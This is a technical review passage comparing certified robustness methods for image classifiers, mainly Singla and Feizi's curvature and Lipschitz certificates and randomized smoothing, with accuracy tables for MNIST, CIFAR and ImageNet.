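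Certified accuracy also collapses at depth without the penalty. These are the figures for sigmoid networks at a radius of 0.5:

| Layers | Ordinary training | Penalty only (γ = 0.01) | CRT (γ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

The certified accuracies are zero because the bound K is loose. The ordinary four-layer network classified 83.27 percent of images correctly under a standard gradient attack. A three-layer network that Singla and Feizi trained against such attacks reached 96.14 percent, but its certified accuracy was also zero. The penalty makes it possible to use K to certify robustness that a network may already have, and it lowers the four-layer network's standard accuracy by only about one point. Larger radii need a stronger penalty. At a radius of 1.58, the four-layer softplus network has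 a certified accuracy of 6.25 percent with γ = 0.01 and 53.19 percent, the figure in the earlier table, with γ = 0.07.

Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi compute the certificates behind these figures only against the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. A full certificate has to cover every other class, because a class with a lower logit can have a closer boundary. The runner-up usually has the closest boundary. In the two-layer sigmoid network with CRT, the mean certificate was 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the class with the lowest logit. But these averages do not prove that the runner-up is nearest for every image, so the published certified accuracies are upper limits on what the method would certify against all classes. If the CROWN-IBP and COAP figures cover every class, as those methods normally do, the comparison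 somewhat favors CRT.

The mean certificates also come from only 150 randomly chosen, correctly classified images. The accuracies must come from a larger set, since no whole number of images out of 150 gives 69.79 percent.

The larger obstacle was scale. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached only about 50 percent standard accuracy, and the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 26.50 percent, using the penalty without CRT. Bounding the curvature only in a region around each image raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary two-layer network on MNIST from 54.17 to 58.06 percent. It made little difference for networks trained with the penalty, and a simple extension to deeper networks brought no significant improvement.

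### A curvature certificate on top of a 1-Lipschitz network

In 2022 Singla and Feizi avoided the depth problem by applying the curvature certificate only to the end of a deep network. They kept the LipConvnet's skew orthogonal convolutions and replaced its last linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer and softplus activations. They call the resulting certificate CRC-Lip.

The network consists of a deep 1-Lipschitz part, g, and a small network, or head, h, that turns g's output into logits. If CRC proves that h gives the same answer everywhere within distance R of g(x), that certificate also holds for the whole network, because g is 1-Lipschitz and an attacker who changes the picture x by less than R therefore moves g(x) by less than R. The curvature bound has to cover only one hidden layer, however many convolutions come before it.

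Adding the head without changing the training gave high standard accuracy but very small certificates. Singla and Feizi therefore trained it as in CRT, with a penalty on the head's curvature and adversarial perturbations of g(x). These perturbations apply to g(x) instead of the pixels, so the attack only has to run through the head.

They also introduced projection pooling, a layer that shrinks the network's internal grids. It uses the fact that the distance from a point to any fixed set is a 1-Lipschitz function of the point. The layer treats two values as a point in the plane and outputs the signed distance to a pair of rays from the origin, whose angle it learns. Ordinary max pooling, which keeps the larger of the two values, cannot represent even a simple 1-Lipschitz function such as √(x² + y²), the distance to the origin.

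On CIFAR-10, the two changes together raised LipConvnet-40's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 55.74 to 65.51 percent, and its standard accuracy from 71.33 to 78.41 percent. The paper's main tables give results for the two changes combined, but its appendix also gives results for pooling alone. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Network | Baseline | Projection pooling | Pooling and new head |
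|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipConvnet-5 | 60.09% | 62.17% | 67.13% |
| CIFAR-10, LipConvnet-20 | 63.31% | 63.25% | 66.45% |
| CIFAR-10, LipConvnet-40 | 55.74% | 54.22% | 65.51% |
| CIFAR-100, LipConvnet-5 | 32.45% | 33.51% | 36.05% |
| CIFAR-100, LipConvnet-20 | 33.99% | 32.75% | 38.54% |
| CIFAR-100, LipConvnet-40 | 28.53% | 27.09% | 38.69% |

Projection pooling helps the five-layer networks but mostly lowers certified accuracy in deeper ones. In LipConvnet-40 on CIFAR-10, it lowers certified accuracy by 1.5 points, and the head and its training then raise it by 11.3. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the head's greater flexibility and how much from the adversarial training, because Singla and Feizi do not report results for a linear last layer trained the same way.

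The ten-point gain at 40 layers is also due to a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10, the best baseline network reaches 63.31 percent certified accuracy, while the best network with the new head, the shallow LipConvnet-5, reaches 67.13 percent. The baseline uses last layer normalization but apparently not the certificate regularizer from the earlier paper. At the larger radius of 108/255, certified accuracy for LipConvnet-15 rises from 31.38 percent with the baseline to 38.30 percent with the new head. The regularized network had already reached 35.47 percent, though the doubt about its Householder code applies to that figure.

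CRC-Lip requires solving an optimization problem for each rival class. This takes a lot of computation with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so Singla and Feizi checked only the ten with the highest logits. The CIFAR-100 figures therefore depend on the assumption that none of the other 90 classes has a closer boundary, which is plausible for most pictures but unproven. In other respects they were stricter than before. They set a certificate to zero if the optimization had not converged, used 15 terms of the exponential series, and divided every certificate by the measured Lipschitz constant of the convolution layers.

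### Later work on curvature bounds

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the iterative search with a formula. If f has slope ‖∇f(x₀)‖ at the picture and its curvature never exceeds K, the certificate against that rival is

( −‖∇f(x₀)‖ + √(‖∇f(x₀)‖² + 2K·f(x₀)) ) / K.

For the example 1 − x/2 − x²/2, with slope ½ and K = 1, the formula gives the exact radius, 1. With the loose bound K = 4 it gives 0.59, less than the 0.69 from the dual value. The formula assumes that f falls as fast as K allows, while the dual search uses the network's actual values at the points it visits. With the same K, a fully solved dual problem never gives a smaller radius than the formula, but the formula needs only one gradient.

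Entesari and colleagues also gave a rule for combining the curvature bounds of two functions applied in turn:

curvature(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · curvature(g) + curvature(f) · Lip(g)².

This covers a wider range of networks than the 2020 bound, including residual ones. It also shows that with 1-Lipschitz layers, where both Lipschitz constants are 1, the curvatures add, so the bound grows only in proportion to depth. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses 1-Lipschitz inner layers in this way to bound the second and third derivatives of networks for control systems.

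A curvature bound is not always better than a Lipschitz bound. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, give the condition: it is at least as tight for perturbations up to size

2 · (Lip(f) − ‖∇f(x₀)‖) / K.

If f has a Lipschitz constant of 2, a slope of 0.5 at the picture and a curvature bound of 10, the curvature bound limits the change in f more tightly than the Lipschitz constant does, up to a distance of 0.3. The improvement is largest where the network is much flatter near the picture than its Lipschitz constant allows. Gradient norm preserving layers are designed to keep the slope close to the Lipschitz constant, so a curvature certificate would add little in the body of a LipConvnet, even if its MaxMin activations were smooth.

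Entesari and Fazlyab credit Singla and Feizi with the first method for bounding a network's Hessian. They go one derivative further by using the actual Hessian at the input and bounding how quickly it can change, which leaves an error that shrinks with the cube of the distance from the input. This helps most for small perturbations. Their method computes the Lipschitz, curvature and Hessian-change bounds together and keeps the tightest. So far their procedure for bounding the change in the Hessian covers smooth, fully connected networks, the same kind Singla and Feizi used in 2020.

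*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shares the two-part structure of CRC-Lip. It bounds the curvature of the training loss with respect to the last layer's input, which gives a certificate for changes to that input. Extending the certificate to the pixels requires a separate Lipschitz bound on all the layers below.

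## Comparison with randomized smoothing

Lipschitz and curvature certificates depend on controlling a network's weights during training. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, treats the network as a black box. It classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies and derives a certificate from the size of the majority. As Singla and Feizi recount, researchers first proposed this voting as a defense without proving a guarantee. Lécuyer and colleagues proved one in 2018, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tighter one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

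### From votes to a radius

The method adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network (the base classifier) on the result and records its answer. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

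σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.32.

Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and few votes can change. The worst possible base classifier for a given pA has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. With that classifier, the winning class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a move of 0.32 is 1.28 noise widths, which lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.5.

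Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 13.9 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. Networks trained only on clean images usually do badly on images this noisy, so smoothing normally requires training on noisy images or a separate step that removes the noise.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. In their tests of smoothing, Singla and Feizi used 100 copies to pick the classes and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, with a 0.001 probability that the bound is too high. If the network assigns 90 percent of the 100,000 copies to the top class, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is still 0.316. With only 100 copies and the same percentage, the bound would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.19. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same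 class, the radius is only 0.95, and a larger radius requires more copies or wider noise.

### Smoothing as a limit on slope and curvature

Brau and colleagues show that Cohen's radius is a Lipschitz certificate. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each class's vote probability gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the formula above. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the Lipschitz bound applies to each score separately, not to the vector of scores.

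Singla and Feizi proved a matching result for curvature in 2020. They showed that averaging a binary classifier's 0-or-1 output over Gaussian noise with variance σ² gives a function whose Hessian eigenvalues all lie between −1/σ² and 1/σ². Their proof differentiates the Gaussian weighting twice, which gives one term that can only lower the curvature and another that can only raise it. Since the classifier's output is between 0 and 1, neither term can exceed 1/σ² in size.

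Singla and Feizi's curvature bound for deep networks grows with depth, but the bound for a smoothed classifier does not. It still doesn't give a better certificate than Cohen's formula. With σ = 0.25, the curvature bound is 16. In the example, with an average of 0.9 and a boundary at 0.5, the one-step curvature formula of Entesari and colleagues would certify a radius of at most 0.22, even if the slope at the picture were zero, while Cohen's formula certifies 0.32.

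### Certainty, cost and choice of network

In 2020 and again in 2021, Singla and Feizi wrote that their results were "not directly comparable" with smoothing, because their certificates are deterministic and smoothing's are probabilistic. Smoothing with a failure probability of 0.001 can indeed overestimate the vote share for about ten of every 10,000 pictures. Someone choosing a classifier can still compare accuracy, certified radius and the computation required, and then decide how much the failure probability matters.

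In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that even a 0.1 percent error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires significantly more samples. The second objection is weak because, when all the votes agree, doubling the number of samples lowers the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong if the code has bugs, as the doubt about the Householder activation shows. Brau and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, another Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. Users of smoothing choose the probability of a sampling error, but they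 can't set the probability of a bug in either method.

The difference in computation is much larger. A 20-layer LipConvnet performs about 220 convolutions to classify and certify a picture, 11 for each SOC layer. Smoothing an ordinary 20-layer network with 100,000 noisy copies of the picture takes two million convolutions, about 9,000 times as many. The curvature certificate also takes far less computation than smoothing, even with up to 600 gradient computations per rival class. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing studies evaluate at most 1,000 pictures because of the computation required. A user who wants only an answer must still run the network on multiple noisy copies, because the guarantee covers the majority vote and not the base classifier's answer on the clean picture.

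Randomized smoothing works with any network, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs a special version of every layer. The Orthogonium library of Boissin and colleagues now supplies many of these layers, including convolutions that skip pixels or process channels in separate groups. It replaces batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values and so breaks the Lipschitz bound, with a layer that only subtracts the mean. Boissin and colleagues report a slowdown of about 10 percent compared with unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

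Attention, the central operation in transformer networks, is harder to constrain. It multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its slope has no upper limit. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing can use a transformer without replacing its attention layers.

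### A direct comparison on MNIST

Despite their caution, Singla and Feizi compared curvature certificates with randomized smoothing in an appendix to the 2020 paper. They tested fully connected networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.5. Their curvature certificates covered only one rival class, so they changed smoothing to a vote between the same two classes. The table shows certified robust accuracy for smoothing at three noise widths and for curvature-based robust training (CRT).

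| Network | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 1 | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, sigmoid | 93.75% | 93.09% | 88.91% | 95.61% |
| 2 layers, tanh | 94.61% | 93.08% | 82.26% | 95.00% |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | 94.00% | 93.03% | 86.58% | 94.99% |
| 3 layers, tanh | 93.69% | 91.68% | 80.55% | 94.16% |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 93.68% | 92.45% | 84.99% | 93.41% |
| 4 layers, tanh | 93.57% | 92.19% | 83.90% | 91.37% |

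CRT leads by 0.4 to 1.9 points with two or three layers, but smoothing at σ = 0.25 leads by 0.3 and 2.2 points with four layers. The theory would suggest this, because the curvature bound becomes looser with every layer, while smoothing's Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise.

With wider noise, the winning class needs a smaller share of the vote to certify the same radius. For a radius of 0.5, it needs 97.7 percent at σ = 0.25 but only 69.1 percent at σ = 1. Wider noise still gives worse results, because it makes the digits harder to recognize. The narrowest noise did best in every row, and Singla and Feizi report no results for even narrower noise, which might have done better. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger problems, because its small fully connected networks don't take advantage of smoothing's ability to work with any architecture.

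### Feizi's work on smoothing

Feizi also worked with Kumar, Levine and Goldstein on *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), which examines how well smoothing works for other distance measures. The lp norm of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the sizes of its pixel changes. The larger p is, the more the biggest change counts, and the l∞ norm is the size of the biggest change.

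For lp norms with p greater than 2, they proved that the largest radius smoothing can certify falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values. The result covers a broad class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across input values. For l∞, the rate is 1/√d. For l2, the norm used in Singla and Feizi's certificates, the exponent is zero, so this limit does not shrink as d grows.

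With Gaussian smoothing, an l2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an l∞ radius of 0.5/√d, because changing all d input values by r produces an l2 change of r√d. This radius is 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, but only about a third of one step on a 224×224 color picture, which is too small to be useful. The theorem implies that no other noise distribution in the class can improve this dependence on d.

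Levine and Feizi's *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (2021) then removed the randomness from smoothing for the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. Their method cuts each pixel's range into intervals at randomly placed points and replaces the pixel's value with the center of its interval. The proof does not require the cuts for different pixels to be independent, so a single random number can place them all. Since image files store only 256 levels per value, there are only a limited number of distinct cases. The method runs the base classifier on every case and computes the average exactly, which makes the certificate deterministic rather than probabilistic. It still accepts any base classifier. But an l1 certificate guarantees an l2 radius that is smaller by a factor of √d, so the method does not replace Gaussian smoothing for l2 perturbations.

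### Certified accuracy as of 2026

Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers have improved considerably since 2022. Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced a new orthogonal layer in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). From a free matrix V it computes

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves length without requiring a truncated series. Their network, BRONet, also uses a loss that stops rewarding increases in the margin once it is already large.

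LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, as SOC does, but applies it to the training updates. Each update multiplies an orthogonal weight matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, so the weights stay orthogonal. Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough, and the trained network only multiplies by stored matrices. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, which rearrange values without changing their norm.

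The table gives the certified robust accuracy, in percent, that Hu and colleagues report at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The extra training images come from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC, 20 layers | 27 million | No | 62.6 / 48.7 / 36.0 | 34.8 / 23.7 / 15.8 |
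| BRONet | 68 million | No | 70.6 / 57.2 / 42.5 | 40.2 / 29.1 / 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 73.2 / 58.8 / 43.3 | 44.1 / 31.9 / 22.2 |
| SOC in a newer network | 83 million | Yes | 78.2 / 67.0 / 54.1 | 48.9 / 37.6 / 27.8 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 78.3 / 67.4 / 54.5 | 49.1 / 37.7 / 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 81.7 / 68.6 / 55.8 | 55.2 / 39.2 / 28.3 |

When used in a newer network and trained on extra images, SOC comes within half a point of BRONet at every CIFAR-10 radius and beats it at the largest CIFAR-100 radius. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to come from more data and better networks, not from better orthogonal layers. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy.

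Smoothing has gained even more from diffusion models. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues passed each noisy copy through a single denoising step of a diffusion model and then through an ordinary pretrained classifier. Together the two models form the base classifier, so Cohen's theorem applies unchanged. With a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, they reached a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 79.3 percent at radius 0.25 and 65.5 percent at 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so smoothing achieves at least 65.5 percent at 0.42, which is at least nine points ahead of LipNeXt. At 0.14 the two are close, and these figures do not show which is better.

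The gap is much wider on ImageNet.

| Method | Passes per certificate | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 86 million parameters | 1 | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with extra images | 1 | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.2% | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Many thousands | – | 49% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (2022) | Many thousands | – | 71% | 54% |

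At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies a smaller share of images than Cohen and colleagues did in 2019 with a ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters. The 2022 smoothing system certifies more than twice LipNeXt's share at that radius, and it certifies a larger share at radius 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.14. Its classifier had the advantage of pretraining on a larger set of images. The smoothing figures come from samples of at most 1,000 images, but the sampling error is only a few percentage points.

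LipNeXt improves with size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. But extra data can help about as much. At radius 0.14, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt while using less than a twentieth as many parameters.

In 2021, Singla and Feizi wrote that smoothing scaled to large, practical networks on ImageNet, but that most existing methods, which bound the Lipschitz constant of a network or its layers, did not. Researchers have since trained 1-Lipschitz networks with two billion parameters on ImageNet, though Singla and Feizi's own curvature bounds have not scaled in the same way. Smoothing is still much more accurate on ImageNet, but it also still needs a large number of noisy samples to give certificates with high confidence, as Singla and Feizi objected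 in 2020.
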